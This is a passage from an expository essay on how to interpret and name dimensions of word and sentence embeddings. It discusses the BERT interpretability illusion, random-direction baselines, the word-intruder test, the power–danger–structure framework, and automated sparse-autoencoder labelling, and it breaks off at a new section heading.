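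Ratings of the extreme words, if available, can give a better estimate. Preacher (2015), in *Extreme Groups Designs*, notes that selecting extreme cases does not bias the slope of the relation. We can therefore divide the gap between the two ends' ratings by the gap between their scores, measuring both in standard deviations of the whole vocabulary. In the example this gives 3.4/6.8, which recovers the correlation of .5. But the calculation assumes that the relation is also linear through the middle, which the extreme words can't show. A property might rise steeply among the top hundred words and stay flat everywhere else.

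Extreme scores also tend to move towards the mean on a second measurement, as Preacher explains. For an embedding, a second measurement could be another training run. If the scores from two runs correlate at .9, the average score of the first run's top ten words will fall from 3.4 standard deviations above the mean to about 3.1 in the second run, and other words will replace some of them in the top ten.

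High scores can still be good evidence when the concept is already known. *The SuperActivator Mechanism* (Goldberg, Stein and colleagues, 2025) studied directions that represent a known concept, such as joy or a car, in models of text and images. In one set of images, even at the best layer, only about 40% of the image pieces that belonged to a concept scored higher than 98% of the pieces that did not. The very highest scores, however, were reliable signs of the concept. Using only these scores raised F1, which combines the share of detections that are correct with the share of cases found, by up to 14 points. Detection got worse when it included scores below the top 5% to 10% for the concept's own pieces.

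So a very high score on a well-chosen direction is good evidence that the concept is present. But someone reading a principal component has to work out the concept from the high scores, and the experiment did not test that.

### Neuron 221

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, tested how far lists of extreme items can mislead. They computed embeddings of 624,712 sentences with BERT, an early language model, using a vector of 768 numbers from its final layer for each sentence. The sentences came from four corpora:

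- 164,246 questions from the website Quora
- 58,645 Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset
- 203,736 items from a random subset of Wikipedia
- 198,085 sentences from online novels

They call each of the 768 coordinates a neuron. For each neuron they examined, they listed the ten sentences in a corpus with the highest values on it and looked for a pattern.

The top examples for neuron 221 had a different theme in each of three datasets. The top Quora questions were about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel" and Johnny Cash's "King of the Hill", which on their own suggest that the neuron responds to song titles, or perhaps to a particular way of asking about them. The top sentences from the question-answering dataset reported events on specific dates, such as an air battle on 15 September 1940 and talks about a new football stadium on 16 June 2006. In the top sentences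 from the novels, characters pulled a document from a briefcase, a business card from a pocket and a walkie-talkie from a coat. Each list alone would have supported a confident label for the neuron, unrelated to the labels supported by the other two.

To find out how common this was, Bolukbasi and colleagues had two annotators read each set of ten sentences. Each set contained the top sentences for a coordinate, the top sentences for a random direction, or random sentences. The annotators knew which corpus a set came from but not which of these three kinds it was.

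| How the ten sentences were chosen | Sets | Both found a pattern | Only one did | Neither did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top sentences for a coordinate | 25 | 80% | 8% | 12% |
| Top sentences for a random direction | 33 | 82% | 18% | 0% |
| At random | 29 | 14% | 38% | 48% |

When annotators found a pattern, it also covered more of the ten top sentences, with an average of 6.8 for coordinates and 6.9 for random directions, compared with 5.1 of the ten sentences in random sets. But the patterns changed with the corpus, and each coordinate had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four corpora.

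Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the paper gives no confidence intervals. With so few sets, the 95% intervals are wide, running from about 61% to 91% for coordinates, 66% to 91% for random directions and 5% to 31% for random sentences. The experiment can't rule out a modest difference between coordinates and random directions, but both clearly produced more patterns than random sentences did.

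The rates also varied by corpus. Both annotators found a pattern in all ten random-direction sets from Quora, but in only two of the six from the novels.

The 14% for random sentences counts only sets where both annotators found a pattern. Adding half of the sets on which they disagreed gives the rate for a single reader. Someone who reads alone, as many researchers do, would see a pattern in about a third of sets that contain none by design.

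### Why the lists look meaningful

One of the three explanations Bolukbasi and colleagues offer is that each corpus covers a narrow range of sentences. A simple linear classifier could identify the source corpus of most sentences from their embeddings. When they compared the top ten values of a coordinate in two corpora, the two ranges overlapped only 38% of the time. In the other cases, every top sentence from one corpus scored higher than every top sentence from the other. The top sentences in a corpus may therefore not be near the top of the coordinate's full range.

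This explains why the patterns differ between corpora but not why there are patterns at all. The paper's explanation for the patterns themselves is local coherence, meaning that sentences about similar things lie close together. Even a random direction will therefore have a cluster of similar sentences near its end.

The ten highest sentences along a direction can all come from one topic even when the direction does not measure that topic. Suppose a corpus has 20 topics with 500 sentences on each. Along a random direction, let the topic centres have a standard deviation of 1, and let the sentences on each topic spread around their centre with a standard deviation of 0.3. On average, the furthest topic centre lies at 1.87 and the next at 1.41. The tenth-highest sentence on the furthest topic is then at about 2.5, while the highest sentence on the next topic is at about 2.3, so the top ten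 sentences typically all come from the furthest topic. Because the direction is random, the next topic along it could be unrelated to the first.

To test this explanation, Bolukbasi and colleagues compared each top sentence's distances to the other top sentences with its distances to its nearest neighbours in the full space. On a scale from 0 to 1, the overlap between the two sets of distances averaged .026 for directions with a pattern and .010 for those without. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but both figures are very low. They are better evidence that local coherence plays some role in the patterns than that it is their primary source, as the paper concludes.

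The remaining explanation is that people see patterns where there are none. One annotator recorded 23 patterns in 40 directions, while another recorded 40 patterns in 25 directions. The annotators did not all read the same sets, so this comparison is rough, but a difference that large makes it risky to rely on one person's labels.

A few unusual sentences can also dominate many lists. In the Quora data, a question about a Snoop Dogg lyric, with several layers of quotation marks, was in the top ten for 56 of the 768 coordinates. The 1% of questions furthest from the others filled 48% of the places in the top-ten lists. Removing this 1%, or even the furthest 10%, did not remove the illusion, so outliers are not its main cause. Counting how many components have the same word among their extremes is still useful, because a word that keeps reappearing may have an unusually long vector and be poor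 evidence for any particular label.

### Global, dataset-level and local concepts

Bolukbasi and colleagues distinguish three ways in which a model might represent a concept.

- A *global concept* has a direction that works throughout the space. From any starting point, moving along it leads to more and more sentences with the concept.
- A *dataset-level concept* also has a direction, but the direction works only in the part of the space that one dataset occupies.
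- A *local concept* is only a cluster. Sentences about mathematics might lie close together, for example, without there being any direction along which sentences become steadily more mathematical.

A top-ten list can look the same in all three cases, so the researchers looked at the whole range of scores to tell them apart. They sorted the sentences of a corpus into five equal groups by their value on a coordinate, then counted how often a given word appeared in each group. In the Quora questions, for example, *quick* became less frequent with each group from the lowest values of neuron 275 to the highest.

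The analysis covered 915 words and punctuation marks that were common in all four corpora. If the counts were in random order, they would rise at every step or fall at every step in only 2 of the 120 possible orders, or 1.7% of cases. Within a single corpus, 23% to 30% of word-coordinate pairs showed such a steady trend. Only 1.9% showed one in all four corpora, but that is still far more than chance would produce in all four, so some global directions exist. Most of the trends within one corpus, however, did not hold in all the others.

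The items with the most consistent trends were the quotation mark (on 125 coordinates), *can* (120) and *is* (99). These have more to do with grammar and style than with the subjects the annotators had found in the top sentences, such as military conflict and school districts. Very common words give steadier counts, so the test is probably biased towards them. Still, it found global structure that a reader would not have guessed from the top sentences.

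The top sentences can also fail to reveal a global concept. If a direction combines ten global concepts, the top ten sentences might include one example of each and appear to have nothing in common. The lack of a visible pattern in the top sentences is therefore weak evidence that a direction is meaningless.

### Random directions in image networks

Researchers had noticed the problem with random directions earlier, in networks that classify images. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) collected the images that produced the highest values on single units, which are the coordinates of a layer, and on random directions. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, one unit seemed to respond to a rounded stroke at the bottom, and one random direction to a loop at the lower left. In AlexNet, which classifies photographs, the top images for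 single units and random directions looked equally coherent. The researchers concluded that the meaning lies in the space as a whole and that single units have no special status.

They judged the images by eye, without blinded readers, and did not count how often they saw a pattern. Some of their labels were also easy to satisfy. For example, "Upper round stroke, or lower straight stroke" covers two features, so more images fit it than would fit either feature alone.

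Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, challenged the conclusion by comparing units with a fixed list of concepts instead of relying on a person's interpretation. They used images in which people had marked the regions showing more than a thousand concepts, such as lamps, wood or the colour red. For each unit, they took the image locations with the highest 0.5% of values and divided the area these shared with a concept's marked regions by the total area covered by either. A unit counted as a detector for the concept if this score was above .04.

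This threshold is low. If the unit and the concept each cover 100 pixels, they need to share only 8, since they then cover 192 pixels together and 8/192 is .042. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

They then applied a random rotation to the 256 units of AlexNet's last convolutional layer, and the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. Smaller rotations caused smaller losses. The rotation removed no information, since the next layer could undo it, so recognisable concepts were tied to the network's own axes, at least in this layer.

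The two results conflict less than their conclusions suggest. The top images for a random direction may share a visible feature without the direction matching any labelled concept well across thousands of images. Bau and colleagues also counted distinct concepts, so a rotated layer's count would fall if many of its directions responded to the same one. Their method relies on high values too, but unlike a top-ten list, it penalises a unit for every region of a concept that it misses. The 2013 observation is good evidence of how convincing such lists can look, but the 2017 result is better evidence on whether a network's own axes are special.

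The status of individual coordinates also depends on the kind of model. AlexNet and many layers of large language models apply a function to each coordinate separately, but word2vec does not. In BERT's final layer, coordinates produced patterns about as often as random directions did, but the experiment did not test whether coordinates matched a fixed list of concepts better than random directions.

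### Principal components

Bolukbasi and colleagues studied coordinates and random directions. Leading principal components are selected for their variance, so the study's 82% figure doesn't estimate how many component labels are wrong.

If most random directions in a space produce readable lists, a readable list can't show that a component is special. A component's label may also depend on the items used, perhaps even more than it did for BERT's coordinates, because PCA computes new directions when the items change. Word embeddings have local clusters too. For example, the four anatomical terms at the low end of word2vec's valence component probably appeared together because their vectors are close to one another.

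Word2vec's coordinates are arbitrary, so comparing the components with them is similar to the comparison with random rotations in *Network Dissection*. Hollis and Westbury could label five of the components but only one of the coordinates. This is better evidence that PCA found useful axes than any of the word lists, because it uses all 12,344 words and compares the components with alternatives.

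### Sampling the whole range

The simplest remedy is to look at words from the whole range of scores, including those near zero. One way is to sort the words by score, divide them into five or ten equal groups and draw a few at random from each. Readers who know the proposed label but not the scores can then try to put the words in order.

Pairs of words give a result that is easier to interpret. The reader sees two words and chooses the one that fits the label better, and the researcher checks whether that word has the higher score. Suppose the attribute correlates with the scores at .5 and the reader judges it perfectly. The expected success rate depends on how far apart the words are:

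| Position of the two words | Expected success |
|---|---|
| One from the top ten, one from the bottom ten | 99.7% |
| One standard deviation above and below the mean | 79% |
| A quarter of a standard deviation above and below the mean | 58% |

About 20 pairs would usually be enough to distinguish 79% accuracy from guessing, but 58% would take about 300. Words about one standard deviation from the mean are a good place to start because they are far more typical than the extremes and still need only a small test.

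In *Principal Components of the Meaning*, Suzen, Gorban and colleagues (2020) show how items near zero can help to interpret a dimension. They applied PCA to a table of 5,000 words and 252 subject categories from Web of Science, an index of research papers. Each entry measures how much a word helps to identify texts in a category. They sorted the categories, rather than the words, into positive, negative and zero groups by their coefficients on each component. If all 252 categories contributed equally, each coefficient would have a size of 1/√252, or .063. They put categories with coefficients below half that size in the zero group.

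On the second component, 63 categories were positive, 58 negative and 131 close to zero. More than half of the categories were also close to zero on each of the next three components. A label based on the two ends of a component therefore leaves out most fields of research.

Suzen and colleagues still based their final labels on the ten categories at each end and the most informative words that those categories share. They named the second component "Nature of Science" and described it as a contrast between discourse and experiment, with words such as *discourse* and *politics* at one end and *clinic* and *therapy* at the other. The zero group can be used to check this label. Astronomy and astrophysics is in the zero group on each of the first five components, although most other natural sciences are on the experimental side. Examining only the two ends would have missed this exception, though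 one exception does not refute the label.

The boundaries of the groups depend partly on the choice of method. Fitting a step-shaped pattern to the coefficients instead increased the negative group on the second component from 58 categories to 115. Showing items from the whole range is safer than relying on where a zero group begins.

### Other corpora and word lists

*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* recommends repeating a reading on several datasets. For a principal component, this means scoring new items with the original direction and mean, then reading the items with the highest and lowest scores. Running PCA again on the new items is also useful, but it doesn't test the original label because it may produce different components.

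The new items should separate explanations that were mixed in the old ones. *Position* (2026), a paper about the study of training dynamics, recommends testing an interpretation on data where the proposed mechanism still applies but competing shortcuts no longer work. For example, if word2vec's second component measures concreteness, abstract and concrete words other than insults and machine parts should still differ on it. For a sentence embedding, questions about songs, dates and pockets would test all three readings of neuron 221 at once, because every item would have the same form.

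Searching more text may not be enough. *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion* (2026) points out that explanations based on examples from a corpus can generalise only from the text in that corpus. If no corpus contains the combination that would separate two labels, someone has to write sentences that contain it. Other corpora also cannot show whether the model uses the direction, as Shi and colleagues note.

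### Blind comparison with random directions

Random directions show how readable the lists are in a given space before PCA has contributed anything. The comparison needs little extra work:

1. Draw random directions and list their top and bottom items in the same format as those of the components.
2. Add some sets of random items.
3. Mix all the lists and give them to at least two readers who don't know which is which.
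4. Record whether each reader finds a pattern and how many items fit it.

Comparing a component with random directions drawn from the whole embedding shows whether it is easier to read than an arbitrary axis. A stricter comparison uses random directions within the space that the first few components span. These directions mix the same high-variance information differently. If they are as readable as the components themselves, the leading space may be meaningful even though its individual axes are not.

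Random directions already show a pattern 82% of the time, so asking only whether there is one is too crude. Even if components showed one 95% of the time, it would take about 90 lists of each kind to detect the difference reliably, and few analyses cover that many components. A better test has readers write a label from half of the extreme items, then use it to pick out the other half from a mixture of high-scoring and low-scoring items. A label that describes only a coincidence in the first half should fail, although one that describes a local cluster may pass.

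Readers should also see words from the middle of each direction, so that they are less likely to mistake a cluster at one end for a property of the whole direction. Programs that write labels need the same comparison, since *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) cites apparently interpretable features in transformers with random, untrained weights.

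## Putting a name to a dimension

Most lists of extreme words fit several names. To choose between them, we need to know what each name rules out, so a name works best as a hypothesis, which should imply that certain unexamined words will not score high.

The third component of word2vec has *servant*, *businessman*, *policeman*, *lawyer* and *journalist* at one end and *compress*, *glide*, *add*, *soak* and *flatten* at the other. Hollis and Westbury suggested a contrast between actors and actions. But the first five words are nouns and the other five are verbs, so part of speech fits equally well, and so does a contrast between social life and the physical world. These three names make different predictions for other words:

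| Word | Actors against actions | Nouns against verbs | Social life against the physical world |
|---|---|---|---|
| *toddler* | *servant* end | *servant* end | *servant* end |
| *persuade* | *flatten* end | *flatten* end | *servant* end |
| *friendship* | near the middle | *servant* end | *servant* end |
| *granite* | near the middle | *servant* end | *flatten* end |

Looking up *toddler* would not help, since all three names predict the same result. *Granite* separates all three.

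### Broad names

The name "social life" would fit one end of at least five word2vec components: the informal words for people on PC1, the insults on PC2, the occupations on PC3, the words about conversation on PC7, and the gangs and militias on PC24. Because it fits all five, it doesn't distinguish any of them from the others. "Abstractness" is also too broad, since it fits *implement* and *evaluate* on PC1, *cynical* on PC2, and *aura* on PC18.

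The same ten words support a narrow name much more strongly than a broad one. If a name, interpreted generously, fits half of all words, it will fit at least eight of ten random words 5.5% of the time. For a name that fits only one word in ten, the chance is about four in ten million. Someone who tries 20 unrelated names of the broad kind has a 68% chance that at least one will fit at least eight of the ten words. The real risk is probably higher, because extreme words tend to come in clusters of similar words.

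### Predicting before looking

A label can be tested in five steps:

1. Write down the label and at least two rivals. One rival should be dull, such as part of speech, formality, word frequency or the topic of the source text.
2. Find words on which the names disagree, leaving out any that helped to suggest a name.
3. Write down where each name places each word, and how many misses would count against it.
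4. Look up the scores and count every miss.
5. If the label needs changing, test the new version on new words.

Twenty words are often enough to compare two names that lead to opposite predictions, because guessing would get 15 or more of them right only about 2% of the time.

The fourth step is harder than it sounds because misses are easy to explain away. If *granite* turns up at the *servant* end, someone who favours the label "social life" might say it belongs there because people build monuments from it. After a few such explanations, any word could fit the label.

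### Power, danger and structure

The choice of names can matter a great deal, and it is still disputed. *Ousiometrics* (Dodds, Alshaabi and colleagues, 2021) proposes replacing valence, arousal and dominance, the modern versions of Osgood's three factors, with power, danger and structure. *Science Advances* published a revised version in 2026.

The data are human ratings of 20,006 English words and phrases, not an embedding. Raters saw four words at a time and chose the highest and lowest on valence, arousal or dominance. Each word therefore has only three numbers, and any new axis must be a combination of them.

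The ratings are correlated: .49 for valence and dominance, .30 for arousal and dominance, and −.27 for valence and arousal. Dodds and colleagues changed the axes in two steps. They first applied singular value decomposition to the centred ratings, which gives the same axes as PCA. They called the resulting components goodness, aggression and structure, with 55.6%, 35.3% and 9.1% of the variance. They then rotated the first two by 45 degrees and called the new axes power and danger. With V, A and D for the three ratings, the result is

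power = 0.50 V + 0.48 A + 0.72 D

danger = −0.72 V + 0.69 A + 0.04 D

structure = 0.48 V + 0.55 A − 0.69 D

Despite its name, the third axis has its high end at *unstructured*.

The change is a rotation combined with a reversal of one axis, so it preserves every distance between words. Either set of scores can also be calculated from the other. For example, *success* scores 0.76 on power, −0.05 on danger and 0.10 on structure, and inverting the formulas gives a valence of 0.46, an arousal of 0.39 and a dominance of 0.48.

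The published coefficients and variances also imply how strongly each new axis correlates with the original ratings:

| New axis | Valence | Arousal | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goodness | .96 | −.21 | .68 |
| Aggression | −.14 | .93 | .61 |
| Power | .66 | .42 | .91 |
| Danger | −.84 | .75 | −.15 |
| Structure | .22 | .31 | −.40 |

Goodness is almost the same as valence, aggression is close to arousal, and power is close to dominance. The last match is unsurprising because the instructions to raters described high dominance with words such as "powerful" and "in control of the situation". Danger is a bigger change because it combines unpleasantness and arousal almost equally.

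The name "aggression" is doubtful. Until 2025, Dodds and colleagues called this axis "energy", which they now describe as a mistake carried over from the older framework. The word *arousal* can help decide between the two names. Its ratings put it at 0.44 on the axis, about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean. Few people would call *arousal* an aggressive word, so it fits the old name better. One word can't settle the question, which should be decided by looking at more words that fit one name better than the other.

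#### What the data and the method add

Dodds and colleagues object to the older framework because its dimensions should be uncorrelated but are not. The correlations are well supported. An earlier set of ratings for nearly 14,000 words, by Warriner and colleagues, had a correlation of .72 between valence and dominance. Saif Mohammad, who collected the newer ratings, suspected that the earlier raters had not properly understood the difference between the two. Dodds and colleagues think the correlations are real and result partly from the broad descriptions given to raters. One older survey, for example, listed "bored" as a sign of low valence, although boredom also suggests low arousal.

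Even if the correlations are real, they do not show that valence and dominance are the wrong concepts. The length and width of Armstrong's metal boxes were also correlated, yet they were the true dimensions. The argument also relies on the dimensions being uncorrelated, but the 45-degree rotation loses that property, since power and danger correlate at −.22.

The choice of power and danger therefore needs other evidence. Dodds and colleagues weighted the words by how often they occur in seven collections of text, including English fiction, Wikipedia, talk radio and Twitter. In all seven, the words leaned clearly towards the safe end of the danger axis, with little or no lean on the power axis. This is useful evidence about which words people use, which the ratings alone could not provide. It is weaker evidence that danger is a basic dimension of meaning, because the lean shows only that people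 prefer safer words.

They also analysed ratings of 2,000 fictional characters on 464 traits and matched the first three dimensions to power, danger and structure without further rotation. The match is more impressive because the data are separate, but it depends partly on how the dimensions are named. The leading traits of the dimension matched to power are *lazy–diligent*, *quitter–persistent* and *unmotivated–motivated*, which "diligence" would describe better than "power".

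### Structure or animacy

The direction of the third axis is well determined, since its variance is far below that of the other two and the sample is large. Its name is much less certain because nobody rated the words for structure. *Stone*, *protocol*, *corporation*, *dictator* and *diplomat* are at the structured end, and *jest*, *confetti*, *dancing*, *popcorn* and *great surprise* are at the other. Dodds and colleagues compare the two ends to a frozen state and a warm one.

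In *Essence of meaning*, a June 2026 guest post on the blog Language Log, Shackleton suggested that animacy might be a better name. Shackleton argued that animacy suits the comparison with temperature at least as well, that many languages mark it in their grammar, and that early humans may have seen much of the world in terms of living agents.

These are reasons to expect animacy to matter somewhere in language, but they don't show that this axis measures it. If it does, living things should be at the opposite end from *stone*. But *dictator* and *diplomat* are at the same end as *stone*, and the lifeless *confetti* and *popcorn* are at the other. The label "animacy" could fit only in a looser sense, such as liveliness. Westbury used human ratings of how alive things are, which would allow a proper test across hundreds of words.

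"Structure" has not passed a test of this kind either. Dodds and colleagues treat *serious–playful* and *predictable–unpredictable* as special cases of it, and also link the axis to the capacity to evolve. A name this broad is hard to contradict. Playfulness is a narrower alternative, and the two names can be compared using words such as *rubble*, which is unstructured but not playful, and *chess*, which is playful but highly structured. If the axis measures structure, *rubble* should be nearer to *confetti* and *chess* nearer to *stone*. If it measures playfulness, the reverse should be true. Dodds and colleagues have released the scores, so anyone can try this with suitable words from the list.

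The name is also a recent addition to the main claim. Dodds's lecture slides, *Ousiometrics* (2026), reproduce the title page of a 2023 version, which called the framework two-dimensional and mentioned only power and danger. One reader of Shackleton's post asked whether any of these frameworks are falsifiable. The ones above are, as long as their supporters say in advance where words such as *rubble* should go.

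### An older third dimension

In *Principal Semantic Components of Language and the Measurement of Meaning*, the 2010 study that placed *serenity* on a map of English words, Alexei Samsonovich and Giorgio Ascoli also had trouble naming the third dimension. They took 15,783 words from the thesaurus in Microsoft Word and gave each a random position in a 26-dimensional space. A program then moved the words so that synonyms pointed in similar directions and antonyms in opposite ones. The first three principal components of the finished map accounted for 95% of the variance.

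Samsonovich and Ascoli called the third component "open/closed". Its closed end has *close*, *detain*, *restraint* and *confine*, and its open end has *release*, *free*, *independent* and *new*. They also called it "freedom" in one place and "dominance" in another, but these names are not equivalent. *Dictator* should score high on dominance but perhaps not on freedom.

They compared the map with human ratings for 451 words. The first component correlated at .80 with pleasure and the second at .39 with arousal, but the third correlated at only .09 with dominance. They explained that pleasure and dominance are strongly correlated in the ratings, so perpendicular components can't match both. This is hard to reconcile with their table, in which dominance also has almost no correlation with the first component (.01). The name "dominance" is therefore poorly supported, and the name "freedom" has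 not been tested.

A dimension can reappear in other data even when nobody has found the right name for it. This component did, so it is not just noise. When Samsonovich and Ascoli built separate maps from other thesauruses, its scores correlated with those of the matching component at .57 for a second English thesaurus, .46 for Spanish, .37 for French and .26 for German.

The fourth component reappeared less well, with correlations of .30 for the second English thesaurus and only .02 for French. It has *advanced*, *soggy* and *slowly* at one end and *basic*, *crisp* and *quickly* at the other. Samsonovich and Ascoli variously described it as "basic" against "elaborate", "copious/essential" and "mixed", of which "mixed" is probably the most accurate.

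The word *freedom* is at the good end of Dodds and colleagues' first axis, which suggests that "open/closed" and "unstructured/structured" are different dimensions, although both names seem to contrast looseness with constraint. Comparing the scores of words that both studies include would give much better evidence than comparing names.

### Emotion words on Reddit

In *Emotion topology*, Plisiecki and Sobieszek (2024) had a theory about what they would find, which made their word lists look clearer than they are. They used 58,000 Reddit comments that people had labeled using a set of 28 emotions. They joined all the comments for each emotion into one document, trained a vector for each document, and ran PCA on the vectors. A comparison with random data supported keeping seven components. They interpreted the first four, mostly as valence, arousal, dominance and, more tentatively, unpredictability.

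The positions of the emotions on the first component support its label. Joy, gratitude and love are at one end, and disgust, fear and grief are at the other. To see whether ordinary words followed the same pattern, Plisiecki and Sobieszek took the 500 words closest in meaning to *emotion* and listed the 30 highest and lowest on each component.

The top of the first component includes *together*, *fun*, *music*, *hate*, *story*, *album*, *would*, *song*, *unfortunately* and *love*. The bottom includes *behavior*, *somehow*, *nobody*, *body*, *pain*, *brain* and *truth*. Plisiecki and Sobieszek point to *fun* and *love* as signs of valence and attribute misfits such as *hate* to noise or to how people used the words. The label "talk about entertainment" fits the top list at least as well. It covers *album* and *song*, and also *hate*, since people say they hate albums.

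The other lists are no clearer. *Wonderful* and *laugh* are at the supposedly calm end of the second component, and the top of the fourth has *tell*, *moment*, *loud*, *little* and *turn*.

Ratings were available for 364 of the words. The first component correlated with valence at .31, which gives the valence label some support but accounts for less than 10% of the variance. The second correlated with arousal at −.13, although the correlation should have been positive if Plisiecki and Sobieszek were right to identify the component's high end as the aroused one. They report a p-value of .14, but a correlation of that size across 364 words should give about .01, so one of these figures is probably wrong. The third component correlated with dominance at −.02.

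They argue that a single word's vector contains much less information than an emotion's, so weak correlations don't refute the labels. That is reasonable, but it also means that the word lists can't support the labels. Both *fun* and *hate* appear at the pleasant end of the valence dimension, and we shouldn't count *fun* as evidence for the label if we disregard *hate*.

### The word-intruder test

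The word-intruder test is a less subjective way to measure whether a list has a theme. A judge sees four of a component's extreme words shuffled with one outsider and has to find the outsider. For example, *mango* would be easy to spot among *lawyer*, *servant*, *policeman* and *journalist*. If the four words have nothing in common, the judge can only guess and has a 20% chance of being right.

In *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings*, Musil and Mareček (2022) applied the test to 512-dimensional word2vec vectors trained mostly on news. They tested both ends of every dimension, which made 1,024 questions for each set of axes. The outsider came from the top 10% of words at one end of another, randomly chosen dimension. Three people, as well as language models, judged the raw coordinates and the axes from independent component analysis (ICA). GPT-3.5 also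 judged the principal components.

| Axes | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw coordinates | 31% | 28% | 27% |
| PCA | not tested | 27% | not tested |
| ICA | 42% | 46% | 51% |

ICA has a clear advantage with all three kinds of judge. All three people agreed on the correct outsider for 19% of the ICA questions but only 9% of the raw ones. Most ICA axes have a theme at only one end, so even a perfect judge would have to guess at the other end and would probably get no more than about 60% right.

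PCA scored no better than the raw coordinates, but its leading components may still be readable. Musil and Mareček suggest that PCA concentrates information in the first few components and leaves noise in the rest, and their score averages over all 512. Someone who reads only the first ten would learn more from a separate score for each component.

People's scores and language models' scores are also not fully comparable. People saw the four most extreme words, while GPT-3.5 saw four drawn at random from the top 20. GPT-3.5 tended to choose words in certain positions, so Musil and Mareček asked each question five times with the words in different positions and required at least three correct answers. A model that guessed at random each time would pass only about 6% of the questions, not 20%. The chance level for GPT-3.5 is therefore uncertain, although it is the same for all three sets of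 axes.

The test measures only whether the top words belong together. It doesn't involve a name, so it can't show that a name is right. Judges would easily pick out *cherub* as the odd word among *implement*, *evaluate*, *finalize* and *strengthen*, the top words of word2vec's first component, but this wouldn't tell us whether the component measures frequency, dynamism or formality. The test also leaves out the words in the middle and doesn't check whether the two ends are opposites. It is most useful as a first filter, because a list that fails it probably shouldn't be given a name.

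### Names for random data

A list that seems to have a theme may still come from data with no structure. Armstrong and Soelberg (1968) showed this in *On the Interpretation of Factor Analysis* by running a factor analysis on random data. The results looked meaningful and were easy to interpret, but any measure of reliability would have shown that they were worthless. Two-thirds of the 46 then-recent papers they surveyed, from six journals, reported no such measure.

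Armstrong and Soelberg recommended splitting the sample, comparing the results with simulated data, and stating a model in advance. All three checks work for embeddings. The first two, like resampling and parallel analysis, can show that a dimension is stable or stronger than chance, but only the third tests what the dimension means.

### Labels written by language models

Large models have too many directions for people to name by hand, so researchers often ask a language model to name them. They usually do this for the tens of thousands of directions that a sparse autoencoder learns. The scoring method would also work for principal components.

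Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe a typical version. For each learned feature, GPT-4o-mini receives up to 15 passages that activate the feature most strongly and writes a short description. A second copy of the model receives the description and 100 new passages, half of which activate the feature, and predicts which ones do. The description's score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives .50.

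This tests a name more directly than the word-intruder test does, because the label has to predict new examples, including some that activate the feature only weakly. Its weakness is that the 50 non-activating passages are chosen at random. Suppose a feature responds to Italian food and the label is "food". If one of those 50 passages is about food, the label will score 99%. If half of them were about other kinds of food, it would score only 75%. Choosing non-activating passages that fit a rival label would make the test much better at catching names that are too broad.

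Korznikov and colleagues asked whether high scores show that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. An autoencoder's encoder determines when each feature is active, and its decoder contains the direction that each feature adds to the rebuilt activation. The researchers trained ordinary autoencoders on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B, along with versions in which one part stayed at or near its random starting values. The table shows results for one common design.

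| Version | Label score | Variance explained | Finding a concept | Editing a fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | .90 | .85 | .72 | .72 |
| Decoder kept near random | .88 | .79 | .66 | .73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | not stated | .57 | .69 | .55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | about 30% of features above .70 | .48 | .64 | .64 |

"Finding a concept" measures how accurately the single best feature predicts something like the topic of a news story, where chance is .50. "Editing a fact" measures whether changing features can alter one fact, such as the country Paris is in, without altering others, such as the language people speak there.

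The autoencoder with a nearly random decoder scored almost as well as the fully trained one on labels and slightly better on editing. Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores are not enough to show that an autoencoder has found meaningful features. They present this as a criticism of the evaluations rather than of autoencoders.

The conclusion is sound, but "nearly random" allows more learning than the phrase suggests. Each direction had to keep a cosine of at least .8 with its starting point, so it could turn by up to 37 degrees and reach a cosine of .6 with a direction perpendicular to that starting point. Two random directions in a space of 2,304 dimensions typically have a cosine of only about .02, so the limit leaves a lot of room for learning. With the limit tightened to .95, the editing score was still .68, so that freedom explains only part of the result.

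The encoder matters more than the decoder for labels, because a label describes when a feature is active and the encoder determines that. With a random encoder, only about 30% of features had labels that scored above .70, whereas the trained version's labels averaged .90. Learning when to activate features does seem to make them easier to describe, and the version that nearly tied on labels could still learn this.

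The autoencoder's large number of features is a simpler explanation for the high scores for finding a concept. Korznikov and colleagues point out that with 73,728 features, some will match a given concept by chance. Someone who searches hundreds of components for one that matches "pleasantness" has the same problem on a smaller scale.

They also tested autoencoders on artificial data with 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of them while explaining about 71% of the variance. The fourth recovered 43%. The autoencoders mainly found the most common features, so a set of accurate labels might still leave out most of the features in the data.

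In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights. In many settings, the label scores were similar to those for trained models. The labels could still be correct, because even a random network's activations depend on the words it receives. A feature might respond to one particular word, and a label naming that word would score well, but it would describe the input rather than anything the model had learned. Heap and colleagues therefore recommend routinely comparing results with those from random models and measuring how abstract the features are.

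A program that labels principal components could take the same blind test as human readers, with two additions. The random directions would include components from an untrained model, and the items whose scores the program has to predict would include some that fit a rival label.

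## Checking a name against external attributes

Ratings of thousands of words can be a much better test of a component's name than a list of its extreme examples. If the name is right, words with higher scores on the component should also have higher ratings for the named attribute. A correlation between scores and ratings supports the name, but it doesn't show that the component measures only this attribute or that no other attribute would fit better.

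The usual correlation coefficient also detects only straight-line relations. Warriner, Kuperman and Brysbaert (2013), in *Norms of valence, arousal, and dominance for 13,915 English lemmas*, collected the affect ratings that Hollis and Westbury used. In these ratings, very pleasant and very unpleasant words are both more arousing than neutral ones. A straight line fitted to valence explains 3% of the variance in arousal, while a curve explains 14%. A component that measured how emotional a word is, whether pleasant or unpleasant, could therefore have almost no correlation with valence. Plotting the ratings against the component scores would reveal the curve.

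### Significance and size

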